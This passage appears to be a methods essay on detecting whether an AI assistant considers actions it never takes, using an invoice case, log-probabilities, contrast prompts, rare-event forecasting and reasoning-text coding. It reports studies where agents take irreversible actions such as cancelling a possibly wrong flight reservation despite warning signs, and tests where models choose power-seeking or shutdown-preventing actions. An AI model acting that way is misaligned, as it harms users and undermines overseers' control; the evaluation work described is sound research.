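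The size of a gap is also hard to interpret, because post-training tends to concentrate probability on the favoured answer. The gap of 11.4 between asking the manager and emailing the supplier could therefore reflect a slight preference that training exaggerated.

### Menus

A common shortcut is to label the actions A, B, C and D, ask the model to choose, and compare the probabilities of the letters, so that each answer is a single token. But the list already mentions emailing the supplier, so a high probability for that letter doesn't establish that the model would have come up with the option unaided. Models may also prefer certain letters or positions, so the tester should at least vary the order of the actions.

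The probability a model gives an option also depends on which other options are listed. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied Jev, a commercial service that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and made almost 300,000 calls, mostly about sorting customers' requests by purpose. Ideally, adding a third option would leave the odds between the first two unchanged.

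Every kind of added option shifted the odds between the right answer and its closest rival. An option from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically moved the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23 in the two main datasets. A paraphrase of the rival moved them by 0.43 to 0.52. With 255 options the shift was about 1, which changes the odds by a factor of 2.7. A small open model that read the options in its prompt, as in a lettered menu, was less stable, and a single added option shifted its log-odds by 0.7 to 1.1. These figures come from items where both leading answers had a real chance, so the odds might move less in clearer cases.

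Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each option almost entirely removed the dependence, but the right answer then ranked first 8.7 percentage points less often. Rajput and colleagues therefore advise reading menu probabilities as relative to the list they came from. The log-probabilities in the invoice example don't have this problem, because the tester scores each text without showing the model the others.

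### Written reasoning and hidden probabilities

If the assistant reasons in writing before it acts, the probability of an action depends on what it has just written. The tester has to average over the possible pieces of reasoning r:

P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

She can't list them all, so she samples some, scores the action after each one and averages the probabilities. Suppose she samples four. Emailing the supplier has a probability of one in a million after three of them and 20% after the fourth, which mentions the supplier. The average is 5%. Averaging the logarithms instead would give about 0.002%, which hides the 20% from the fourth sample.

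This has the same problem as repeated sampling. If the assistant's reasoning leads to the supplier once in 1,000 runs, 200 samples will usually miss it and the score will be far too low. Scoring the action immediately after the prompt avoids the sampling, but it leaves out the reasoning that the company's assistant does before acting.

The tester often can't obtain the model's probabilities. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped providing log-probabilities for arbitrary text from one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Wagner and Abend, in a May 2026 version of their paper, describe these probabilities as unavailable for closed models, though sampling can often approximate them. Sampling works for a verdict, since the tester can ask 100 times and count how often the model answers "True". But if a text has a probability of one in 1.8 million, she would need over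 five million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. She could score the actions with an open model instead, but the results would describe that model and not the company's assistant.

### Answers ranked first but never produced

Scoring is most useful when sampling finds nothing, and one experiment shows how much the two methods can differ. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) about 1,700 questions on who married someone, who wrote a book, which record label represents a musician and which company makes a product. They drew 1,000 answers per question at temperature 1, plus one greedy answer, and had another model mark them right or wrong. If the recorded true answer was missing, they added it by hand.

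Gekhman and colleagues then ranked the answers to each question in four ways. Three used the probabilities described above: the total, the length-adjusted total and the probability of "True". The fourth used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations after it has processed the question and answer. They trained the probe on separate questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one. They measured each method by the share of right–wrong pairs in which it scored the right answer higher.

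One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma's scores were as follows.

| Answer | Total probability | Length-adjusted | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
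| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order (of 8) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

In 1,000 samples, Gemma produced "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses". When asked to judge answers, it accepted "Volvo Buses" readily, but it accepted "BMW Group" just as readily. Only the probe ranked both correct answers highest.

The probe also scored highest for every model and every type of question. Its score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best method based on probabilities, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. Among the other three methods, the probability of "True" always came first.

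In 56% of the questions, none of the sampled answers was right. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. This fell to 7.2% when the true answer also had to have a total probability below 1%. Greedy answers were right 21% of the time, and choosing the sampled answer the probe ranked highest raised this to 24%. Adding the true answer to the candidates raised it to 32%, so the models often failed because the samples lacked a right answer that the probe could have identified.

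Chance could account for some of the 9%, particularly where a model gave only a handful of different wrong answers. The probe may also have learned partly to recognise well-formed answers, because the right answers in its training data matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, which tends to produce odd text. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the wrong answers in the test came from ordinary sampling and many were well-formed names such as "BMW". The three models are also small by current standards, and Gekhman and colleagues didn't test larger ones because of the cost.

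For the invoice, the most relevant lesson is that even 1,000 runs without an option don't show that the model lacks the information to recognise it. But the result doesn't show that the missing answers were under consideration. The researchers wrote the true answer into the prompt, and the probe judged it only then. They themselves describe these as cases where the model is extremely unlikely to consider a right answer while generating. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses when it writes. (Finding options that are active inside the model before anyone mentions them takes different methods, which a later section covers.)

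The experiment also relied on answers whose correctness doesn't depend on context, such as "Volvo Buses", so the researchers could label thousands of them to train a probe. But whether the assistant should tell the supplier depends on its instructions, the contract and the company's policy, and reasonable bookkeepers may disagree. The tester could train a probe on decisions that experienced bookkeepers had marked as suitable or unsuitable, though the probe would learn those bookkeepers' judgment. If it ranked telling the supplier first, she would know that the model's hidden state contains enough information to identify the action as suitable once someone has suggested it.

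## Changing the context to see whether a missing option appears

If the assistant doesn't come up with the option unaided, the tester can change the context a little at a time, without writing the option out in full, and see when it starts to appear. In a contrast test, she keeps the decision the same, changes one feature of the context, and compares how often the assistant tells the supplier with and without the change.

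To keep the decision the same, the researcher has to leave the facts and tools unchanged. If she added a contract clause requiring the company to report billing errors, the assistant might well write to the supplier, but only because she had changed what it ought to do. It would be better to reword the request or draw attention to something already in the documents.

### From a paraphrase to naming the option

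The changes below run roughly from weak to strong.

| Change | Example for the invoice | What it supports if the option appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Handle this invoice" instead of "Process this invoice" | The option was within easy reach | Whether it was simply rare and turned up by chance |
| Different role or language | "You are the company's accountant", or the same prompt in Spanish | The model connects the option with these facts | Whether it does so in its real role |
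| Relevant fact made salient | A sentence repeating that the company has long bought from this supplier | The model can get from the facts to the action | Whether it would notice the fact unprompted |
| Advising someone else | "A colleague has received this invoice. What should she do next?" | The model can come up with the action for someone else | Whether it would apply the advice to its own work |
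| Hint | "Think about who else the error affects" | The model can take the last step | Whether it would have got that far alone |
| Naming the option | "One possibility is to tell the supplier" | The model can carry out the action and is sometimes willing to | Whether the option would ever come up |

If a missing option appears after a paraphrase, it was probably available to the model all along, but if it appears only after a hint, the hint may have supplied it. This ranking of context changes is only a rule of thumb, since giving the model a new role can change its behaviour more than a vague hint does.

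Two checks help show whether a cue created the option. As with the listing prompts, the tester can add the same cue to an invoice that matches its purchase order and see whether the assistant contacts the supplier just as often. She can also show the cue without the invoice to a few people or another model and ask what action it suggests. "Think about who else the error affects" would probably lead some of them to suggest contacting the supplier, so it gives away part of the answer.

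Naming the option is most informative when the assistant still never tells the supplier, because failing to think of the option then can't be the whole explanation. The assistant may judge the action improper, or it may ignore the suggestion, as agents sometimes do with solutions they have already seen. A reminder in the system prompt would then do little good.

### Testing the difference

In the invoice example, suppose the supplier's record shows monthly orders going back 17 years. The tester adds the sentence "We have bought from this supplier every month for seventeen years." As a control, she adds a different sentence of the same length from the record to a separate copy of the original prompt: "This supplier delivers to our north warehouse on Tuesdays and Fridays." Both sentences mention the supplier and lengthen the prompt, but only the first gives a reason to care about the relationship.

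| Context | Runs in which the assistant tells the supplier (of 200) | Two-sided p against baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 1 |
| Role of accountant | 2 | 0.50 |
| Control sentence about deliveries | 0 | 1 |
| Long relationship mentioned | 9 | 0.004 |
| Advising a colleague | 31 | below 0.0001 |
| Hint | 74 | below 0.0001 |
| Option named | 118 | below 0.0001 |

When the assistant advises a colleague, the tester counts runs in which it recommends telling the supplier, because it doesn't send anything itself.

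The p-values come from Fisher's exact test. To compare the baseline with the long-relationship edit, the tester pools the 400 runs, which include nine sightings. If the edit made no difference, each sighting would be about equally likely to fall in either group. The chance that all nine fall in the edited group is

(200/400) × (199/399) × … × (192/392) ≈ 0.0018

Doubling this to allow for a difference in the other direction gives 0.0036. With no sightings at baseline, five in the edited group would give p = 0.06 and six would give p = 0.03. A difference based on two or three sightings is therefore weak evidence that the edit had an effect, although even one clear sighting shows that the option is available in the edited context.

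The result also doesn't show that the option was absent at baseline. Zero in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, and nine in 200 with a rate of about 2% to 8%. The edit may have raised the rate from 1% to 4%, for example. The tester can therefore say that mentioning the relationship makes the action more common, but not that it introduced the action.

The control sentence is the fairer comparison because it rules out effects of length and of mentioning the supplier again. The control also has no sightings, so the p-value is the same. A single sighting with the control would have raised the p-value to 0.02.

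She should also allow for the number of changes she tries, because trying enough contexts will eventually produce a low p-value by luck. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. With the six changes in the ladder, 0.0036 becomes 0.02, which is still below 0.05. With 20 changes it would become 0.07. The count has to include abandoned attempts, so she should write down her planned changes before she starts. If she prefers to explore freely, she can pick the most promising context, repeat it with fresh runs, and do a single test on those runs, which needs no correction.

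She should mix the baseline and edited runs in random order, so that an unannounced update to the model doesn't affect only one group. She should also try several sentences about the relationship, since one wording could be causing the effect. If she used ten wordings for 20 runs each, and eight of the nine runs where the option appeared used the same wording, she would have learned about the effect of that sentence rather than the effect of mentioning the relationship.

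### Wording matters less than the situation

Models often give a different answer when the same choice is placed in a new setting. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,442 prompts such as "Choose a random number" and ran each one 30 times. They then placed the same choice in 30 everyday scenarios, such as picking a number for a raffle ticket, and counted how often the most common direct answer came up again. Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, chose 42 in 73% of direct answers but in only 13% of the scenarios, where 3 became the most common choice. When the choice was a butterfly, the share of monarch answers fell only from 100% to 93%.

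Across four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a single answer made up more than 65% of the direct samples for an average of 53% of prompts. Only about a quarter of these answers persisted when the scenario changed. The researchers counted an answer as persisting if its share of direct samples multiplied by its share across scenarios exceeded 0.40.

Vo and colleagues also ran the test on four successive training stages of Olmo. From the end of pretraining to the final stage, the share of prompts with a favourite that persisted in a new scenario changed little (9.8% to 12.6%), while the share with a favourite that did not persist rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Much of the concentration that post-training adds therefore seems to depend on how the question is posed, so a modest change of context may well reveal actions that repeated sampling missed.

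However, the scenarios do more than reword the question. A butterfly for a birthday invitation should look attractive, and a small number may suit a raffle ticket, so some favourite answers may have disappeared because a different answer suited the new setting. The study also tracked whether a dominant answer persisted, but a dominant answer can become less common without a missing action appearing.

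A plain paraphrase seems to do much less, at least for facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) compared questions that stayed close to a Wikipedia sentence with more natural versions of the same questions, and found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 tests across 13 models. A tester who tries ten paraphrases and finds nothing has therefore probably learned little more than she would have from extra runs of the original prompt.

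### Stored but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model that answers a question wrongly lacks the fact or just fails to retrieve it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and collected eight answers per question. They count a fact as encoded, meaning stored in the model, if the model reproduces it when given the original text up to the answer. They count it as known if the model can also answer ordinary questions about it in both directions, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

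Let g(q) be the share of gradable answers to question q that are right. A fact is encoded if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of two questions that include the original text. It is known if g(q) > 0.5 for all four ordinary questions, which differ in direction and phrasing.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. When the models could reason before answering, this share fell to 11–12%. With reasoning, these and similar models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those they had not encoded. Reasoning also made right answers more consistent, which suggests it did more than give the models extra attempts.

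The two definitions make part of this gap unavoidable. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering any question about a fact correctly, with or without the original text. It would get at least five of eight answers right for a given question 81% of the time. The fact would then have a 96% chance of counting as encoded, which requires success on at least one of two questions, but only a 42% chance of counting as known, which requires success on all four. Calderon and colleagues report similar results with other thresholds, but changing the threshold doesn't change these requirements.

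Their comparison of question directions doesn't depend on that difference. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed the order. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. The models could therefore recognise answers that they had trouble producing, and the difficulty depended on the question's direction.

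Calderon and colleagues suggest this may also explain answers like "Volvo Buses", which the model never produced but a probe could identify. The right context might elicit such answers without access to the model's activations.

The distinction applies only loosely to actions. The researchers knew which passage each fact came from, but the idea of telling a supplier about an undercharge has no single source. The tester could write the opening of a bookkeeping textbook case about an undercharge, stop before the recommendation, and have the model continue. If the model writes that the bookkeeper should tell the supplier, it can connect that action with this kind of situation. If it doesn't, she has learned less, because the textbook might recommend something else. She can also compare runs with the assistant's reasoning on and off, without changing the prompt.

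### Cues that nearly give the answer

Brand recommendations closely parallel the ladder of cues, because researchers can list the established brands in advance and see which ones are missing. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models for up to five brands of drill, hiking jacket and other products. They then tracked two well-known brands that never appeared when the prompt named only the product. Each zero below comes from 240 lists, as does each percentage for a prompt that gives detailed needs.

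| Prompt | Lists including Craftsman drills | Lists including L.L.Bean jackets |
|---|---|---|
| Product only | 0% | 0% |
| Shopper's needs described | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Language from the brand's own marketing | 81.3% | 88.5% |

In one of the needs prompts, a teacher wanted a tough, affordable waterproof jacket for school field trips. None of these prompts mentioned either brand. The 240 lists for each brand came from 20 such shoppers, with two requests per shopper to each model, so the averages may combine shoppers for whom the brand came up often with others for whom it never did.

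The bottom row shows that the models had learned something about the brands. Malthouse and colleagues call this conditional retrievability, and they caution that it doesn't mean the models have a complete or accurate picture of either brand. They also describe the marketing prompts as unrealistic, since ordinary shoppers are unlikely to use a company's own sales language. A model that answers "L.L.Bean" to such a prompt may be identifying the source of the words more than choosing a jacket.

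The middle row therefore matters most for judging consideration. Describing a suitable shopper brought up Craftsman in about a third of the lists but rarely brought up L.L.Bean, even though the two brands looked the same in the product-only lists and ended up almost equally retrievable. A zero at baseline doesn't show how much help an option needs, so the tester should report the weakest cue that worked and how often it brought up the option.

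### When the tester supplies the option

At the top of the ladder, the model is given the option and only has to choose it. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, separated coming up with an option from choosing one, using real requests from online forums. They used the products mentioned in people's replies as reference answers, although a mentioned product wasn't necessarily suitable.

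Llama 70B, an open model, was first asked to make three lists of 20 products for each request, which were merged into one list of up to 40. The merged list included at least one reference product for 77% of car requests, 96% of laptop requests and 57% of headphone requests. The model then chose from its own list. When the list included a reference product, the model chose one 27% of the time for cars, 47% for laptops and 39% for headphones, so it often listed a reference product without choosing it.

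In another test, four models chose between a reference product and four popular alternatives. When given the customer's request, they chose the reference in 46–63% of cases for cars, laptops and headphones, and in 91–97% of cases for software and hardware. GPT-5 chose the reference software in 96.7% of cases with the request, but in only 1.8% when asked for the best product in general without it.

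This is weaker evidence than it looks that models recognise a suitable product once someone supplies it, because the reference was often the least popular of the five. The researchers had taken the other four from the top of a popularity list. A rule that always picked the least popular product, without reading the request, would have chosen the reference 64–98% of the time, depending on the product category, and outscored every model in every category. Hallak and colleagues do not claim that the models used this shortcut, but because it works so well, a high score can't show that a model understood the customer's needs.

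They therefore ran a more balanced test, pairing each reference car with an alternative that people mentioned about as often. GPT-5.4 chose the reference in 46% of cases when given the real request and 15% when given another customer's. Most of the difference came from cases where the model chose neither car when given the other customer's request. When it chose one of the two cars with the real request, it picked the reference 57% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance (95% confidence interval 46–67%).

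The invoice test could have a similar flaw. If the tester offers "tell the supplier" alongside three dull accounting steps, the assistant may pick it because it stands out. The alternatives should resemble the target, as with placebo actions, and the tester should repeat the choice with an unrelated invoice.

Hallak and colleagues also checked whether models would have preferred the products they left out. Whenever a model's own car recommendation differed from a fixed alternative taken from the replies, they showed the model both cars, in each order, without saying where either came from. The six models chose the alternative both times in only 1.9–6.5% of cases. A missing option may have little effect on the outcome, because the model would have rejected it anyway. The same could be true of telling the supplier, and the tester can check by asking the assistant to choose between that option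 and its usual action, in both orders.

A context can also make an option more likely without making it appear. For 69 car requests, Llama 70B's list omitted the reference product the researchers had chosen. In 28 of these, adding the request still raised the average per-token probability of the product's name. The lists and the scores came from different prompts and possibly different versions of the model, so the comparison is rough. A tester with access to log-probabilities could similarly look for a rise after a weak cue, even when the option is still missing from the sampled runs.

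### Broad requests and their parts

Another comparison narrows the request without mentioning the target. "Process this invoice" allows a payment, a change to the books or a message, while "Write the next message about this invoice" allows only a message. Any message that suits the narrow request also suits the broad one, so a model that considered the broad request thoroughly should sometimes respond to it with the same messages.

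If the assistant treated the broad request as a choice of branch followed by a choice within it, its probabilities would satisfy

P(action | broad) = Σ P(branch | broad) × P(action | branch)

The tester can compare this with what the assistant does in the broad task. In the 200 runs, its first action was to send a message 122 times: 121 to the manager and one to the legal team. Suppose it writes to the supplier in 10% of runs when she asks only for the next message. If it chose recipients the same way in the broad task, about 12 of the 122 messages should have gone to the supplier, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.9^122, or about three in a million. The narrow request must therefore have changed what the assistant considers or what it prefers, but the tester can't tell which from this result.

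*Generation Space Size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of related prompts to test measures of how many different answers a model has available. In one pair, for example, the first prompt asks for a song idea and the second asks for an idea for a song, poem, movie or book. In other pairs, one prompt adds requirements to the other. A good measure should give the broader prompt the higher score.

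On 9,300 pairs and five small models, the two best measures scored the broader prompt higher in 59–75% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Both were versions of EigenScore, which embeds ten answers and measures how widely the embeddings spread. Yu and colleagues judge every measure by the number of answers a model should have available. A wrong ranking can therefore mean either that the measure failed or that the model produced less variety for the broader prompt.

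The benchmark compares sizes and doesn't check whether the song ideas reappear among the answers to the broader request. A model could score perfectly by offering many movies and books but no songs. For the invoice, the tester needs to collect the actions from the narrow requests and look for each one in the broad runs.

### Estimating a rate over many contexts

A contrast test covers a few contexts that the tester chose, but the company may want to know how often its assistant will tell suppliers about undercharges across thousands of real invoices. The simplest way to estimate this is to draw undercharged invoices at random and run each once. The share of runs in which the option appears estimates its average rate, even if the rate varies between invoices. If the option never appears in 2,000 such runs, the 95% upper bound on the average rate is 0.15%.

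An average can hide rare contexts in which the assistant nearly always acts. If one in 1,000 undercharged invoices is such a context, a random sample of 2,000 has a 14% chance of including none. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict such extremes from a smaller sample in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability of a behaviour separately for each prompt, then work out how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

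For a probability p, they define the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the highest probability by the same constant.

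Suppose the tester tries 1,000 undercharged invoices, and the model's highest probability of telling the supplier is 5% and its tenth-highest is 1%. Going from one invoice in 100 to one in 1,000 therefore multiplies −ln p by 0.65, from 4.6 to 3.0. Two more tenfold steps, each reducing it by the same factor, bring it to about 1.27, so the most favourable of 100,000 invoices should have a probability of about 28%.

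This calculation uses only two of the ten points to keep the arithmetic short, and a small measurement error can change the forecast a lot. If the highest measured probability were 8% instead of 5%, the forecast would be 47%. With 100 runs per invoice, the difference between five sightings and eight could easily be chance. Fitting all ten points reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the assistant never tells the supplier in the 1,000 invoices, the tester can't fit a line.

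Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For specific sentences giving harmful chemical or biological information, the forecast was within a factor of 10 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

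A second experiment was closer to the invoice case. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine and asked the model to choose between two actions, one of them bad, such as increasing its own power or preventing a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the bad action were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 points when the highest probability in the smaller sample was below 50%. But the questions listed both actions, so the experiment doesn't establish that the method can forecast when a model will come up with an action itself.

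The method also assumes that the tested prompts and the later ones come from the same source. If the company starts buying from suppliers in another country, a forecast based on its old invoices may no longer be accurate.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied even rarer events, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They used temperature zero, so all the randomness came from the inputs. For each type of input, they asked how often the model would rank a particular token first as the next token. They obtained the true rates from over four billion inputs, then tried to estimate them with about 65,000 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the events even once.

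They compared two approaches. Importance sampling draws more of the inputs likely to produce the event, then gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. If p(x) is an input's real probability and q(x) is its probability in the skewed sample, each occurrence of the event counts as p(x)/q(x). The other approach fits a distribution to the model's activations or logits and extends it to values that never occurred in the sample. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling usually did best.

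The tester can use the weighting idea without the rest of their method. Suppose 1% of the company's undercharged invoices come with a note about a long relationship. She makes 200 runs with such a note and 200 without. Notes then appear in half of her sample, so each sighting with a note gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. With nine sightings in the runs with a note and none in the others, the estimated overall rate is 9 × 0.02/400, or 0.045%. This estimate could be far too low, because oversampling helps only with contexts she already suspects, and the 200 runs without a note are still consistent with a rate of up to 1.5% for the other 99% of invoices.

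Wu and Hilton's full methods don't transfer to the invoice example. They used very small models, with one to four layers, and inputs whose tokens they drew independently, such as strings of unrelated English words. The output they looked for was a single token, whereas telling the supplier takes many tokens, and the tester needs a judge to recognise it. A lettered menu would reduce it to a single token, but would also give the model the option.

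## Looking for options in reasoning text and internal activations

If the assistant considers an option but always chooses another action, that option won't appear in the tester's counts. She can also look for it in the reasoning the assistant writes before it acts and in its activations.

### Coding the written reasoning

In the first section's invented example, the assistant never told the supplier, but it mentioned doing so in its reasoning in 9 of 200 runs. A passing mention is weaker evidence than a considered refusal, so the tester gives each run one of five codes.

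| Code | What the reasoning might say | Runs (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | "The order is approved, so I'll pay the invoice." | 191 |
| Mentioned only | "Someone could let the supplier know. Next, the payment details." | 4 |
| Compared with another action | "I could write to the supplier or to the manager. I'll write to the manager." | 2 |
| Rejected with a reason | "Telling the supplier would cost the company $4,000, so I'll just pay." | 2 |
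| Planned but not carried out | "I'll pay this and then email the supplier about the error." | 1 |

The text counts as a mention only if it names the action. "The supplier charged too little" doesn't count, because it doesn't mention telling the supplier anything. If the assistant compares two actions and then gives a reason against one, the run counts as a rejection. The last code applies only to a plan the assistant drops without explanation, so the tester has to read to the end of the run.

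The comparisons and rejections are the best evidence that the assistant considered the option as a possible action. The dropped plan also shows this, but it points to a different fault. The assistant had already decided to write to the supplier, so the company should find out why it stopped after the payment.

### Agents that saw a solution and did not use it

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, applied a similar scheme to agents, which are models that work through a task by issuing commands. They placed a complete solution where the agent would probably find it. For programming tasks (SWE-Bench) and general command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench), the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. For everyday tasks such as managing email (AppWorld), it was a command that, according to its help text, "returns the complete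 solution to this task".

The agents often encountered the solution without using it. On Terminal-Bench, three models encountered the file in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, the open model gpt-oss-120b encountered the command in 97.5% of runs and called it in 0.5%.

Engländer and colleagues then had another model, GLM-4.7, sort into five categories the runs in which an agent saw the solution but didn't use it. The table gives the percentage of these runs in each category.

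| Category | gpt-oss-120b, Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b, AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b, SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7, AppWorld | GLM-4.7, SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned | 50.0 | 78.3 | 96.8 | 75.7 | 99.6 | 98.5 |
| Mentioned, no plan to use it | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0.8 | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rejected as a possible trap | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rejected in favour of own approach | 4.9 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
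| Planned but not carried out | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The agents almost never gave a reason for leaving the solution alone, and none wrote that it might be a trap. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore solutions rather than reject them. They overstate this in their discussion by claiming that the reasoning in these runs never mentions the solution, since gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in half of its Terminal-Bench runs. Some mentions, though, are hardly evidence that the agent thought of using the command. In one AppWorld run, the judge counted a mention when the agent only listed "solution" among the available apps, between a note-taking app and a bill-splitting app.

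The judge received only the three turns after each appearance of the solution, so it would have missed any later mention. It also judged its own model's runs. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts and found the quoted evidence correct every time, but the error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

An agent might also avoid the file because using it would feel like cheating to a person in its place, but not write down that reason. Two results are evidence against this explanation. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solutions it had seen 18% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 46% of the time when it reasoned at greater length. When the researchers interrupted it just as it found a solution and asked whether anything it had observed could be relevant, its use of the solution rose from 37% to 53% of runs. But the agent may have taken that question as permission, so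 deliberate avoidance isn't fully ruled out.

### Counting the actions an agent weighs

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, counted the steps at which an agent's reasoning weighs two or more actions for its next move. For example, "I could ask the manager or write to the supplier" contains two candidate actions. Their strict definition treats "Check the drawer, then check the cabinet" as one plan. A search of several places is also one plan, even if the agent discusses where to start. An action that the agent raises and then sets aside still counts as a candidate.

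The study tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, on household tasks in a text simulation. A judge model labelled 300 steps for each combination of model version and prompt type. Before further training, the model wrote out a comparison of actions in 7.7% of steps when the prompt listed the possible actions and in 1.0% when it did not. Across five kinds of further training, the rates were 9.7–12.7% with the list and 2.0–8.3% without it. The model therefore seldom wrote out a comparison, even when given the list. Some of the increases are too small to trust, since a rise from 1.0% to 2.0% is a rise from three steps to six.

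One version of the model received rewards by coin flip during training, so it could learn nothing about the tasks from them. That version had the highest comparison rate without the menu and tied for the highest with it. It also wrote the longest answers, which gave it more room to mention alternatives. More comparisons in an assistant's reasoning therefore don't necessarily mean it has become better at thinking of options.

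The judge's labels are uncertain. It labelled a step as an action revision when the agent seemed to propose one action and then abandon it for another. A review of 60 of these steps confirmed only 40, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 77% for the share of correct labels. In most of the errors, the judge had treated the choice of where to begin a search as a change of mind. Che and colleagues report no such review for the comparison labels, which came from the same judge and prompt. The invoice example has only nine mentions, so the tester can read them all herself, along with a sample of the other 191 runs.

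An agent can also reject an action in its reasoning and then take it. In one example from Che and colleagues, the agent writes that heating an apple in the microwave won't work, considers the stove, and then uses the microwave, which works. The tester should always compare the reasoning with the action.

### How much a mention matters

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive a warning sign before an irreversible action. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search lists one reservation but gives a match count of two, so the agent could cancel the wrong person's flight. Of 36 agents built on earlier models, 23 took the irreversible action in more than half of their runs on tasks like this.

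Zhao and colleagues searched the reasoning for references to the number of matching records. For several models, including MiniMax M2 and two versions of Qwen3.5, the reasoning mentioned this number in 85–100% of the runs in which the agent acted. In those runs, the agent wrote that there were two records but still changed the one it could see.

This shows that citing a fact isn't enough to stop an agent, but it doesn't show that the fact had no influence, because the percentages cover only runs in which the agent acted. Suppose an agent cites the second record in 190 of 200 runs and acts in 95 of those, and also acts in all ten runs where it doesn't cite the record. About 90% of the runs in which it acts would then include the citation, even though it acts half as often when it cites the record.

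Changing what the search returned gives better evidence. The 36 agents acted 79% of the time on average when nothing indicated a second record, 54% when the search gave the number of matches, and 20% when it listed both records. Giving the number therefore reduced acting on average, but far less than listing the records did. The three newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, always looked up the second record when the search gave the number of matches, and then never acted, so Zhao and colleagues' finding may not hold for current models.

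The tester can check a reason in the same way. If the assistant writes that telling the supplier would delay the payment, she can add a line to the documents saying that queries do not delay payments. If the assistant then starts telling the supplier, the reason probably mattered. If it doesn't, the reason may have been an afterthought, or another objection may have been enough to stop it.

### How the Jacobian lens works

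Reasoning text can also leave out something that shaped the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it writes "8" without mentioning a spider. Yet *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found the word "spider" in the model's activations using the Jacobian lens, which was also used in the blackmail experiment in the first section.

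1. The researchers take the activation at one layer and one position in a text, which is a long list of numbers.
2. They calculate how a tiny change in each number would change the numbers in the model's final layer, both at that position and at later ones. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian matrix.
3. They average these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix for each layer.
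4. To read a new activation, they multiply it by the matrix for its layer and then convert the result into a score for every token, as the model does with its final layer.

In symbols,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

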